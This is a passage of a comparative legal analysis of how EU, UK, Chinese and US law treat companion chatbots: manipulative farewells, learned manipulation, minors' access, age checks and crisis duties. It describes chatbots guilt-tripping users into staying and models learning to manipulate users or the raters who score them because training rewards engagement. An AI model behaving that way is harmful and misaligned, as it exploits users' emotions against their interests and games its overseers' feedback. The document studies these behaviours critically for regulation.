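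Whether a harm is significant depends on how severe it is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects, and how vulnerable they are. Brief and reversible effects can count if they occur often. The Commission recognises that psychological harm can build up unnoticed. A regulator may act before an addiction has developed if one is reasonably likely.

Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b). The Commission reasons that anyone can be lonely, so loneliness is not a specific social or economic situation. A company that exploits loneliness may still break Article 5(1)(a), but the regulator has to identify a manipulative technique. Lonely adults are among the people most likely to want a companion chatbot, but Article 5(1)(b) protects them only if they are also old, disabled or in a situation such as extreme poverty.

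### Whether a regulator must prove intent

Article 5(1)(a) covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, and the Commission states that intent is sufficient but not necessary. It gives the example of a well-being chatbot that pushes some users into exercising without rest or water, which could cause a heart attack. The chatbot can fall under the ban even if its provider wanted only to keep people healthy. Goutbeek argues that proving purposeful manipulation means demonstrating intent, which is difficult when a chatbot's behaviour comes from training rather than explicit programming. This is wrong as a description of the whole test, which also covers unintended effects.

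Goutbeek's argument has some basis in the word "purposefully", which describes the technique. A harmful effect is not enough if the technique was not purposefully manipulative, and it is odd to speak of a purpose that nobody had. The Commission addresses this by including techniques that "objectively aim" to undermine a person's free choice, even if no human intended them to. It accepts that a system can learn such techniques from its training data, or because manipulating the people who rate its answers leads to better ratings.

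Under the Commission's test, incidental manipulative behaviour does not count if the company has taken suitable precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. Regulators should also consider whether the company could have foreseen the harm. The test is therefore closer to negligence than to intent. Now that researchers have published figures for five popular apps, a companion company would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen guilt-inducing goodbyes. A court could still accept Goutbeek's reading if it gave "purposefully" its ordinary meaning.

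### Unfair commercial practices in the EU and the UK

The part of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive that comes closest to manipulation by a companion is its ban on aggressive practices. It requires that:

1. a business uses harassment, coercion or undue influence, which means exploiting a position of power over the consumer to apply pressure;
2. this significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice, or is likely to; and
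3. the consumer therefore makes a transactional decision that they would not have made otherwise, or is likely to.

A transactional decision is one about buying, paying for or keeping a product, or about using a contractual right. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive also includes the decision to continue using a service, for example by scrolling further through a feed. On that reading, the directive can cover a reply that keeps someone chatting, even if no purchase is involved.

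This test is easier to meet than Article 5 because it does not require significant harm. A likely effect on the consumer is enough, and intent is not required. The average consumer is assumed to be reasonably well informed and observant, but in 2024 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even this person's decisions. If a business can foresee that a practice will mainly affect a group that is vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, the practice is judged by its effect on an average member of that group.

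The directive also blacklists some practices as always unfair. One uses guilt to sell, by telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk unless they buy. A companion that begs the user to renew because it will otherwise be deleted comes close to this, but the item covers the trader's livelihood, not the product's survival, so a regulator would probably have to use the general test.

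These rules are too vague. Goutbeek reports that the Commission's own 2024 review found them not clear or effective enough against addictive design and dark patterns, which are interfaces that steer people into choices they did not want to make.

The UK had the same rules when it was an EU member. Since April 2025 they have been part of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which contains nothing specific to chatbots. Under a similar test to the EU's, a practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence that is likely to lead the average consumer to make a different transactional decision. But the Act defines vulnerability more widely, to include people's circumstances as well as their age, health and credulity. A recently bereaved or isolated user could therefore count as vulnerable in the UK, whereas the Commission excludes loneliness from Article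 5(1)(b).

### Article 8(6) of the Chinese companion rules

Article 8(6) is much shorter than its European counterparts. It prohibits a provider from:

1. using emotional manipulation or similar means
2. to induce a user to make an unreasonable decision
3. that harms the user's lawful rights and interests.

The rules do not define emotional manipulation. Duan and colleagues call this prohibition the "decision manipulation red line" and give investment advice and improper pressure to spend money as examples. The provision does not mention intent, though the word "induce" suggests some steering towards the decision. The harm does not have to be significant.

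The Chinese test differs from the European ones mainly in the word "unreasonable". The European tests compare what the person did with what they would have done without the influence. The Chinese test also requires a judgment about whether the decision itself was reasonable. Suppose a companion pressures a user into renewing a cheap subscription that he can afford and enjoys. The company may have broken EU consumer law, because he had meant to cancel, but under Article 8(6) it can argue that renewing was sensible. The Chinese wording therefore protects people from bad outcomes more than it protects their freedom to choose, and it requires officials to decide what a sensible person would do.

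The draft of December 2025 was broader in some respects. According to Mayer Brown (2026), it prohibited algorithmic manipulation and misleading information, and listed emotional manipulation among the ways of damaging a user's mental health or dignity. The final text, in City-Yuwa's translation, mentions manipulation only in connection with decisions, and its clause on mental health now gives verbal abuse as the example. The manipulation clause therefore no longer covers a companion that torments a user with guilt without getting him to do anything, but the mental health clause is open-ended, so a regulator could still apply it to that case.

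### Deception and unfairness in the United States

Deception and unfairness are separate tests under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, and the FTC does not have to prove intent for either.

| Test | What the FTC must show |
|---|---|
| Deception | A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers; they are acting reasonably in the circumstances; and the point is material, meaning likely to affect their choices about a product |
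| Unfairness | A practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury; consumers cannot reasonably avoid it; and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it |

The deception test fits false claims, such as a chatbot persona's claim to be human. If a company aims a product at a particular group, such as children, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand the claim.

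Unfairness seems better suited to emotional pressure because it does not require a false statement. Manipulation matters mainly to the second element, since people cannot easily avoid an injury if the seller has interfered with their ability to decide freely. The first element, substantial injury, is harder to prove because the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness says that emotional impact is not ordinarily enough. Injury usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety, and small losses to many people can add up to a substantial injury.

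De Freitas and colleagues argue that manipulative goodbyes fit legal definitions of dark patterns, and cite a 2022 report in which FTC staff described such designs as impairing consumers' autonomy. The description fits, but the report did not change the law, and a practice that impairs autonomy is still unfair only if it causes substantial injury. De Freitas and colleagues also liken the tactics to the "subliminal" techniques in the AI Act. Guilt-inducing messages are fully visible, so they are closer to the act's purposefully manipulative techniques.

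Washington's new companion law, *ESHB 2225*, requires operators that know a user is a minor, or that aim their companions at minors, to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause the chatbot to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user. Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots* (2026) lists examples from the law, including excessive praise and prompting a minor to come back for emotional support. IAPP's *A view from DC* adds asking for purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". California has no comparable prohibitions, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026).

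Nobody has to show that the child made a distorted decision or suffered harm. The legislature has already decided that prolonging an emotional relationship with a child in these ways is wrong, and a breach counts as an unfair or deceptive practice under the state's consumer law, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Before the bill passed, *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, objected to its wording and called for objective requirements that companies can test, based on concrete product features. This is a fair criticism of "excessive praise", because people will disagree about how much praise is too much. It is weaker against the item on purchases, since a tester can search a chatbot's replies for requests to spend money on the relationship.

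### "I'll miss you so much if you leave"

Suppose that a healthy but lonely woman of 45 pays for a companion app and knows that it is an AI. At eleven at night she tells it that she is going to bed. It replies, "I'll miss you so much if you leave," which Goutbeek gives as an example of a reply that the Digital Fairness Act should prohibit. She feels bad about going, chats for another twenty minutes and then goes to sleep.

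The claim under Article 5(1)(a) satisfies the first element, at least on the Commission's reading, if the app regularly answers farewells this way. The reply uses guilt to override a decision she has just announced. It does not matter that she can see the message, because the preamble to the AI Act also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist. It is doubtful that the reply appreciably impaired her judgment, since she left twenty minutes later. The claim fails on harm, because losing a little sleep is not significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) does not help her, because loneliness is not one of the vulnerabilities it covers.

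Her chances are better under EU consumer law. She decided to keep using the service, and De Freitas and colleagues' experiment suggests that ordinary adults react similarly. The company will reply that one sad sentence is not undue influence. It can point out that a more desperate plea kept participants only about 26 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye. The British claim is much the same, except that her isolation can count as a vulnerability.

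In China, Article 8(6) would probably not apply. The reply may be emotional manipulation, but staying up for twenty minutes is hardly an unreasonable decision, and it is hard to name a lawful interest it harmed. She may have a stronger case under the separate duty to let users leave.

In the United States, the FTC could argue that the reply is deceptive because software does not miss anyone. But she knows she is talking to software, and a reasonable user might take the line as part of the fiction. An unfairness claim fails because there is no substantial injury. Washington's list does not protect her because she is an adult. If she were 15 and the company knew it, the reply would fit the law's general description, since it prolongs an emotional relationship. A violation would then depend on whether the company had taken reasonable measures to prevent the reply.

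The results change if the same words appear when she tries to cancel her subscription and she renews for a year, or if they appear every night for a year and she becomes seriously ill from lack of sleep.

| Test | One late night | She renews for a year | Serious illness after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Fails on harm | Probably fails on harm, unless the cost is heavy for her | Strong on harm; the link to the replies is in dispute |
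| EU unfair practices law | Arguable | Good claim: renewing is clearly a transactional decision | Arguable for each night; no need to prove the illness |
| UK unfair practices law | Arguable; her isolation may help | Good claim | As in the EU |
| China, Article 8(6) | Probably fails: no unreasonable decision | Depends on whether renewing was unreasonable | Good claim if the replies caused the lost sleep |
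| FTC deception | Weak: she knows it is software | Stronger, because the claim affected a purchase | Weak, as on one night |
| FTC unfairness | Fails on injury | Money lost, but she could have refused | Possible; the company will say she could have logged off |
| Washington's list | Does not cover adults | Does not cover adults | Does not cover adults |

The words are the same in every column. Consumer law works best when someone pays, and Article 5 works best when someone becomes seriously ill. Most manipulative goodbyes lead to neither. They take a few minutes from each of many people, and only the EU and UK consumer rules offer adults a reasonable claim for that lost time.

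### Influence that nobody designed

A manipulative reply to a user's goodbye is an easy case because an investigator can point to the message. Suppose instead that a companion chatbot agrees with a user slightly too readily for eight months, and shows a little more interest when he complains about his friends than when he praises them, because conversations about grievances last longer. No single message is manipulative. Nobody at the company chose this behaviour either; the model learned it because training rewarded longer conversations.

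The Commission reads Article 5 as covering manipulation that a system has learned. A regulator must still identify a technique, and a slight bias across thousands of messages does not look like one. To detect that bias, the regulator would have to compare many conversations with those of a version trained differently. Goutbeek points out that regulators have no clear way to observe personalised conversations that last for months. Users cannot tell them much either, because they are aware of each conversation but may not notice the cumulative effect.

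It is also hard to identify a decision that meets the legal tests. The man in this example never decided to give up his friends. He answered a message late one week and skipped a birthday the next month, and each choice was small and reasonable enough at the time. Article 5(1)(a) and the consumer laws require a decision that he would not otherwise have made, and Article 8(6) requires an unreasonable one. China's separate clause on dependence, Article 8(5), fits this case better because it does not require a decision.

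Causation is also harder to show over eight months than with a single reply. The man may have changed jobs or been depressed in that time. The Commission excludes harm caused by outside factors that the company could not reasonably have foreseen or controlled.

One response is to define manipulation by whose interests it serves. Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, in *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, use the term for interface patterns that exploit people's impulse to form and maintain relationships, so that users act in the product's interests instead of their own. This definition covers learned patterns as well as designed ones, and it does not require any particular decision to have been distorted. But someone still has to establish what the user's own interests are, and the man might say that he prefers the companion to his friends.

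Another is to make companies look for the risk themselves. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, lists "harmful manipulation" among the systemic risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce. The code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the AI Act legally requires these developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. The code's definition of harmful manipulation includes influence that people cannot reasonably detect, exerted over many turns of a conversation, which describes the man's situation well. Developers must assess this risk even if nobody has identified a victim.

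The duty does not fully cover companion chatbots. Goutbeek reads the code as concerned mainly with people who use AI to persuade or deceive others, and wants it to state that it also covers a system's influence on its own user. The duty also applies only to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, the threshold set by the AI Act. People formed strong attachments to much smaller models years ago, and companies can still build companions on models of that size.

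Regulators could also examine what a company trains its chatbot to achieve. Reading millions of private chats for signs of manipulation is impractical, but an engineer can check whether the training rewards the chatbot for keeping users talking after they say goodbye. The company's product tests would also help. If the company releases a new version because tests showed that it keeps people talking after they try to leave, the company can no longer claim that the effect is incidental.

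Not testing how its chatbot influences people may protect a company under China's ban on aiming to make users dependent, but it is riskier under the Commission's reading of Article 5. A company can rely on the exception for incidental manipulation only if it took precautions against reasonably likely harm, and it will struggle to show this without such tests.

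## Rules for children and teenagers

China, the UK, California and the EU all protect minors more strictly than adults, but from different things. China bans virtual partners and virtual relatives for anyone under 18. The UK plans to keep sexual role-play away from the same age group. California's SB 243 doesn't restrict the type of relationship but requires reminders and limits on sexual content. The EU has general duties towards children but no rule about the roles a chatbot may play for them. Nearly all the trials of attachment and loneliness recruited adults, so legislators have to extrapolate from adults when they write rules for children.

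### China: forbidden relationships and parental controls

Article 14 of the Chinese companion rules bars providers from offering minors "virtual intimate relationships", even if a parent consents. Teenagers aged 14 and over may use other companion services without a guardian's consent, but younger children need it.

Article 14 is more naturally read as allowing virtual friends, because if the ban covered them, few companion services would be left for the consent rule to govern. A virtual best friend is still a difficult case. City-Yuwa's translation gives relatives and partners only as examples of intimate relationships, and a friendship can be just as intimate, since a 15-year-old may tell a best friend things that she would never tell a cousin.

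Article 17 also requires providers to get a guardian's consent before they process personal information about a child under 14. A chatbot has to process what a child writes in order to answer, so the guardian of a 12-year-old must agree to both the service and the use of the data. Providers must also audit how they handle minors' personal information, or hire a specialist firm to do it. For minors of any age, Article 8(4) prohibits content that might lead them to copy unsafe behaviour, cause them extreme emotions or encourage bad habits.

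These rules depend on knowing who is a minor. Providers must ask users' ages at registration, but because children can lie, Article 14 also requires "effective measures" to identify them, without specifying which. When a provider identifies a user as a minor, it must switch the service to minor mode or take other measures that state rules allow. It must also give users a way to appeal. Minor mode must include time limits and regular reminders of reality.

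Parents get four further controls, which differ in how well they suit a chatbot:

- They can receive alerts about safety risks. The rules do not define a risk, so a cautious company might send an alert whenever a child mentions being sad.
- They can see an overview of how the child uses the service. The draft, as Singer and Sheehan describe it, let guardians receive summaries of chat records. An overview could be limited to hours and characters, or it could list the subjects the child talks about.
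- They can block particular characters. This works in an app with a fixed cast, but in a general-purpose chatbot the same model plays every part, and a child can describe the blocked character again in a new conversation.
- They can limit spending, which is the easiest control to build because games already have it.

Providers must offer these controls, but parents decide whether to use them, so children with inattentive parents get less protection. Geopolitechs expected companies to find the draft's minor-mode provisions extremely difficult to implement, and the final text leaves most of the practical questions to the companies.

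### California: SB 243, a veto and the laws of 2026

SB 243 gives operators three duties towards users they know to be minors. They must:

1. tell them that they are talking to an AI, even if that is obvious;
2. remind them at least every three hours, during continuing use, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human; and
3. take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

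Operators must also warn all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. The three-hour reminder applies only to users the operator knows are minors, whereas China's two-hour reminder applies to everyone.

All three duties are weaker because they apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor. SB 243 does not require age checks, so a company that never asks knows of few minors except those who mention their age in conversation. Another Californian law, AB 1043, should reduce this problem from January 2027. It requires operating systems and app stores to ask for a user's age when someone sets up an account, and to pass an age bracket to apps that request it. A developer that receives the bracket then counts as knowing the user's age range. The law does not require proof of age, so a child can still give a false birth date, but a parent who sets up a child's phone can enter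 the real one.

In 2025 the legislature also passed a much stricter bill, AB 1064. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of, for example, encouraging self-harm, having sexual conversations or putting agreement with the child above the child's safety. Few companies could have met this standard, because a determined user can usually provoke such a failure even when developers have made it rare. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October, the day he signed SB 243, because he feared it would lead to a total ban for minors.

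Eleven months later, on 10 September 2026, Newsom signed a group of child-safety laws that include limits on chatbot sessions, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026). The laws also penalise technology companies for harm to children, as Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) reports. Session limits avoid the main problem with AB 1064 because engineers can enforce them with a timer, whereas they cannot guarantee that a model will never produce harmful output.

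### Other states and Congress

Washington's new law regulates a minor's relationship with a companion chatbot more closely than SB 243 does. The chatbot must remind minors every hour that it is not human. Operators must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit or suggestive dialogue, and the law lists mimicking a romantic partnership as a manipulative engagement technique. It is the closest American equivalent to China's ban on virtual partners, although it does not mention relatives. New York's companion law imposes no separate duties towards minors.

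US states had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Ambrose warns of a patchwork of rules that is hard for companies to follow and does little for children. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that companies are pressing states to word the rules so that some of their key products are exempt. If an exemption covers the assistant that most teenagers use, the law will not cover much of the conduct that prompted it.

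The GUARD Act would be the strictest American rule. As introduced, it would require chatbot providers to verify the age of every user, including existing customers, and a typed birth date would not be enough. Minors could not use AI companions, even with a parent's permission. The bill defines a companion as a chatbot that gives human-like responses and is designed to encourage or facilitate simulated emotional interaction, friendship or therapeutic conversation. A prosecutor could argue that this definition covers an assistant trained to be a sympathetic listener. Companies could be fined up to $100,000 for chatbots that solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide.

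The GUARD Act had not become law by early December 2026, and there are competing bills. The House of Representatives passed its own package of online child-safety measures in June, but differences from the Senate's bills left its prospects unclear, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee then advanced four proposals on addictive design and chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless", as Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports.

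Two newer Senate bills rely more on parents. The SAFE KIDS Act, from John Curtis and Adam Schiff, would set federal standards for safety, privacy and parental control (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted proposed parental safeguards and a ban on romantic interactions with children (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026). Teenagers could still use chatbots as friends under that approach.

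### The United Kingdom: "intimate functionalities"

Under the British plan of 15 June 2026, "romantic companion" chatbots will have to enforce a minimum age of 18. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology described these as chatbots designed to simulate sexual relationships or role-play. Other chatbots will have to restrict "similar intimate functionalities" for under-18s.

The second part could affect ChatGPT and every other assistant, depending on what "intimate" means. The UK government's June policy statement gives the word a narrow meaning, referring to features that enable "sexually explicit or sexual role-playing content". In its July response to the public consultation, the government again described the measure as a ban on "sexualised AI chatbots". On this reading, a chatbot may call a 14-year-old "my love", say that it thinks of her all day and ask her to keep their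 relationship secret, as long as it avoids sexual content.

Ministers first consulted on a wider question, whether the way AI can "mimic human relationships" might put children at risk, the radio station LBC reported. The department observed that children may disclose intimate thoughts to AI and credit it with empathy. The government's product-safety guidance for schools already has wording that would suit a wider rule: it warns against systems that imply emotions or personhood, or try to cultivate personal relationships with users. Sexual content is easier to define and has few defenders, which may explain why ministers settled on it in the June plan.

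Parliament has given ministers powers to set restrictions but has not itself set an age limit for companion chatbots. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK under-16s social media rules to reach into gaming and AI chatbots*, Part 3 of the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 requires ministers to impose some restriction by age or function for under-16s. The age limit of 18 for romantic companions is therefore the government's choice. In December, ministers laid regulations before Parliament that raise the minimum age for social media accounts to 16, starting on 26 May 2027. Telecompaper's *UK govt confirms initial 11 social media sites* lists the platforms, which include YouTube and Discord but no companion chatbots.

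No minimum age for companion chatbots is in force yet. For now, the Online Safety Act requires the chatbots it covers to shield British children from pornography and from content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

### The European Union: a call for a minimum age

On 26 November 2025 the European Parliament voted by 483 to 92, with 86 abstentions, for a minimum age of 16 for social media, video-sharing platforms and AI companions. Parents could allow children to use them from 13. The resolution is not binding, because only the European Commission can propose such a law. Two months earlier, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had promised a panel of experts, but only on a minimum age for social media. The planned Digital Fairness Act could include rules on companions, but the Commission had not announced plans to propose a minimum age for them.

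Parliament's scheme gives parents more say than China's does. A 15-year-old could have a virtual partner with parental consent, which a 16-year-old would not need. Some member states have their own rules. Italy's 2025 AI law requires parental consent for children under 14, the same age as in China, but it applies to far more kinds of AI than companions.

Article 28 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms that minors can use to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. It also prohibits advertising based on a user's profile when the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 recommend that platforms keep built-in AI chatbots off by default for minors and not encourage minors to use them. This recommendation covers a chatbot that a social network adds to its message screen, but not a separate companion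 app, unless that app also counts as a platform.

### What British teenagers use chatbots for

In 2025 Vian Bakir and Andrew McStay of Bangor University surveyed 1,009 British users of AI companions aged 13 to 18. They found these users by screening 1,279 teenagers, only 270 of whom did not use AI companions. *Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) reports that 78% of the users used ChatGPT. Their most common reason was to get advice, followed by entertainment and curiosity. Romance and sex came last, at around 5%.

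The researchers counted general-purpose chatbots as companions, so their figure of 79% for companion use is not comparable with results from surveys that ask only about companion apps. Just over half of the users had confided something serious or important to a companion at least once, and a third used one on most days. Two-thirds thought that AI had no effect on their friendships, while 7% were withdrawing into their relationships with AI. Most knew that AI cannot feel, but nearly a quarter believed it can.

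McStay concludes that policymakers should worry about teenagers confiding in chatbots rather than having romantic relationships with them. The figures support this as a criticism of the British plan. Around 50 of the 1,009 teenagers gave romance or sex as a reason, while more than 500 had confided something important. Even a fully effective ban on sexual role-play could leave nearly all those confidences unaffected. The plan's stricter part also applies to specialist products, whereas most of these teenagers use an assistant.

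A ban on romantic companions could still be justified even if few teenagers use chatbots for romance. Some teenagers will also have been reluctant to tell a researcher that they use a chatbot for sex, and someone who came for advice may end up in a romance. Behaviour on dedicated apps can be very different. Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that a product manager for Glow, a Chinese companion app that its developer, MiniMax, removed from several app stores in 2023, said 80% of users had suggestive or sexually explicit conversations with their characters. That figure covers users of all ages and comes from one company, but it suggests that a survey dominated by ChatGPT is a poor guide to how people use products built for romance.

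China's rules fit the Bangor results only slightly better. They prohibit virtual partners and relatives but let a 14-year-old confide in a virtual friend in minor mode. The ban on excessively catering to users in ways that cause dependence also applies to that friend, and it is the Chinese rule most relevant to a teenager looking for advice. By contrast, if courts decided that ChatGPT was a companion under the GUARD Act, the Act would cut off most of the teenagers in the survey, including those who use ChatGPT sensibly.

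McStay would regulate emulated empathy instead of romance. McStay also chaired the group that wrote the IEEE's recommended practice on the subject, and so has a stake in its adoption. The practice's 29 recommendations include telling users when they start that the system's empathy is simulated, repeating this during long sessions, looking for early signs of dependence, and steering distressed users towards people. These measures would cover teenagers who confide in ChatGPT and still let them use it. They would need testing, since most users in the survey already knew that the chatbot has no feelings and many confided in it anyway.

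### A boyfriend and a grandfather

Suppose a 15-year-old girl uses a general-purpose chatbot for homework, and the company that runs it knows her age. She asks it to be her boyfriend and talks to it every night for a month. The conversations are affectionate but not sexual. Later she asks it to speak as her grandfather, who died in the spring, and teaches it his jokes and his nickname for her.

| Rules | The boyfriend | The grandfather |
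|---|---|---|
| China, Article 14 | Forbidden as a virtual partner, if the rules cover the service | Forbidden as a virtual relative, on the same condition |
| California, SB 243 | Allowed, with notices and limits on sexual content | Allowed, with notices |
| Washington, from January 2027 | Company must take reasonable measures against it | Not on the list as such; techniques that prolong the relationship are |
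| GUARD Act, if passed | Barred if the chatbot counts as a companion | The same |
| UK plan | Probably allowed while there is no sexual role-play | Allowed |
| EU, present law | Allowed, unless the chatbot exploits her age and significant harm is likely | The same |
| European Parliament's proposal | Needs parental consent if the chatbot counts as a companion | The same |

In China, the company cannot know on the first night whether the girl's request will lead to a sustained relationship, since she may only want to rehearse a scene for her drama class. If the company waits to find out, it may end up supplying a virtual partner to a minor. Its safest course is therefore to refuse every such role to anyone under 18, even for a drama rehearsal. A letter in the grandfather's style would be less risky, because a single letter is not a relationship.

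Under Article 14, a mother cannot let her daughter talk to a chatbot that imitates the girl's dead grandfather, even if she thinks that hearing his jokes again will help the girl grieve, or wants to join in. The state has a reason for caution, since a child may find it harder to accept a death if a chatbot answers as the dead person every evening. But the trials of companion chatbots did not test bereaved children, and some may find a few conversations comforting. An absolute rule is easier to enforce than one that depends on how a particular child is coping, but it also denies any benefit to children who would cope well.

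In California the same conversations could continue for months. The service would tell the girl that her chatbot boyfriend is artificial, which she already knows, and would remind her only if a session lasted three hours. The 2026 session limits may reduce the time she spends with it, but they apply equally to a chatbot that tutors her in geometry.

British ministers would treat the two requests differently, because one could become sexual and the other presumably would not. Yet the girl might become more attached to the grandfather. She loved him before the chatbot existed, and a reply begging her not to leave him again could affect her more than anything the boyfriend says. Of the rules in the table, Washington's comes closest to addressing that reply, because its list covers what a chatbot does to keep a child talking as well as who it pretends to be.

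### Errors in age checks

These outcomes assume that the company knows the girl is 15. Age assurance means establishing or estimating a user's age. Methods range from asking users to type their birth date, to estimating their age from a photograph of their face or from what they write and when they are online, to checking an identity document.

Age estimates are least reliable near the legal age limits, where accuracy matters most. In tests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2024, the better face-based systems were wrong by about three years on average on one set of photographs. That is accurate enough to tell a child of 10 from an adult of 30, but three years is most of the gap between 14 and 18, the two ages that matter under China's rules. A service can catch more teenagers by requiring people to look well over 18, but this also inconveniences more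 young adults.

A hypothetical companion app has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors. If its age estimator recognises 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, it misses 10,000 minors and flags 45,000 adults.

| | Original setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Minors recognised | 90,000 (90%) | 97,000 (97%) |
| Minors missed | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Adults wrongly flagged | 45,000 (5%) | 135,000 (15%) |
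| Adults as a share of everyone flagged | 33% | 58% |

The stricter setting protects another 7,000 minors and puts another 90,000 adults into minor mode, where they lose any virtual partner until they prove their age. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the 7,000 minors would otherwise suffer and how much trouble it is for an adult to appeal. A company that is fined for every child it misses, but not for wrongly flagging adults, will choose the stricter setting even when the benefit to children is small.

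Identity documents establish age more accurately, but they don't prove that the person using the phone is the document's owner. After the Chinese rules took effect, several companion apps reported an influx of users from Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen and began to require identity checks before use, according to Sixth Tone. A child can still borrow a grandparent's identity, as children did to play games. The UK government has asked Ofcom for a rapid study of how to establish that someone is over 16, which is harder than checking for 18 because many 16-year-olds have neither a driving licence nor a credit card.

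### Privacy and confidential help

Age checks affect adults as well as children, because a company cannot identify minors without checking everyone. This is more serious for companion chatbots than for games, because a database that links a person's name to a year of confessions about their marriage would attract blackmailers. Ambrose opposes age verification and blanket bans, which she sees as applying failed social media policies to chatbots. She prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms.

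The European Commission published a design for an age-verification app in July 2025 that lets people prove they are over 18 without giving a website their name or birth date. A companion chatbot company using it would learn only that the user is over 18. This weakens the privacy objection to age checks, though a child who borrows an adult's unlocked phone can still pass.

The Constitution also limits American rules for minors. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites, because states may keep minors from seeing sexual material that is obscene for them. The ruling does not settle whether a state may bar minors from all companion chatbots, which would also block conversations about exams and grief.

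Parental controls can harm teenagers. Advice was the main reason for use in the Bangor survey, and some teenagers ask a chatbot for advice because they can't ask at home. A boy who thinks he is gay and has hostile parents may tell a chatbot first. If the parental overview lists "sexuality" among the week's subjects, it exposes him to the parents he fears. If a child describes abuse by a parent, an alert sent to that parent can put the child in danger.

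Other services for young people often protect confidentiality. Childline, the British helpline, keeps calls private unless it believes someone is in serious danger. California lets children aged 12 and over consent to counselling in some circumstances. But chatbots lack a counsellor's training and professional duties, and may agree with a frightened child's worst idea. The case for confidential access to a chatbot is therefore weaker than for a counsellor, and is strongest where no counsellor is available.

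Parents can have some control without reading the conversations. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT that let a parent set quiet hours and switch off some features on a linked teenager's account. The parent cannot see the chats but may get a notification if there are signs of acute danger. China's Article 14 allows the same arrangement, with an overview that shows parents usage times and spending but not topics of conversation. A provider could also let a teenager name a second trusted adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, whom it would alert if a conversation suggests that a parent is the danger.

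Outright bans protect teenagers from badly designed companions but also take away well-designed ones. Large companies can comply by closing their services to minors, as Character.AI did with open-ended chat, but some of those users will look for smaller apps with weaker checks. In July, users left Doubao and Qwen for other apps, which shows that demand can outlast a product. Teenagers have less reason to look elsewhere if a rule still allows them a restrained, non-romantic chatbot. This is an advantage of the Chinese approach for those over 14, and of the Kim-Husted bill over the GUARD Act.

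## What a provider must do during a conversation

Age limits and bans on certain relationships determine who may use a companion chatbot and what form it may take. Other duties apply only during a conversation, and a user can trigger most of them in one long evening.

Suppose a man of 40 opens a companion app at 7 p.m. and talks to a virtual girlfriend until midnight. At 11 he tells the chatbot that he has cancelled on his brother for the third time this week because he could not stop chatting. At 11.40 he says he is going to bed, and the chatbot replies that it has one more thing to tell him. At midnight he writes that he wants to die. The app works only by text and has no web search or sharing, so the UK's Online Safety Act does not yet cover it.

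| Time | China | California | New York | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.00: opens the app | Notice that it is an AI | Notice only if a reasonable person would be misled | Notice that it is not human | Notice unless this is obvious | Nothing specific |
| 9.00: two hours | Reminder about time | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 10.00: three hours | Nothing | Nothing for adults | Second notice that it is not human | Nothing | Nothing |
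| 11.00: signs of dependence | Reminder that an AI generates the replies; second reminder about time | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| 11.40: tries to leave | Service must stop promptly | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Consumer law may apply | Consumer law may apply |
| 12.00: says he wants to die | Help, and a call to his emergency contact | Referral to a crisis service | Referral to a crisis service | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |

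### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

Article 18 of the Chinese companion rules requires providers to take effective measures to alert users that they are dealing with an AI, not a natural person. The full English text in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* contains no exception for users who already know. New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) has no such exception either. It requires the operator to give a clear and conspicuous notice, in speech or writing, at the start of an interaction, but the operator need not do so more than once a day.

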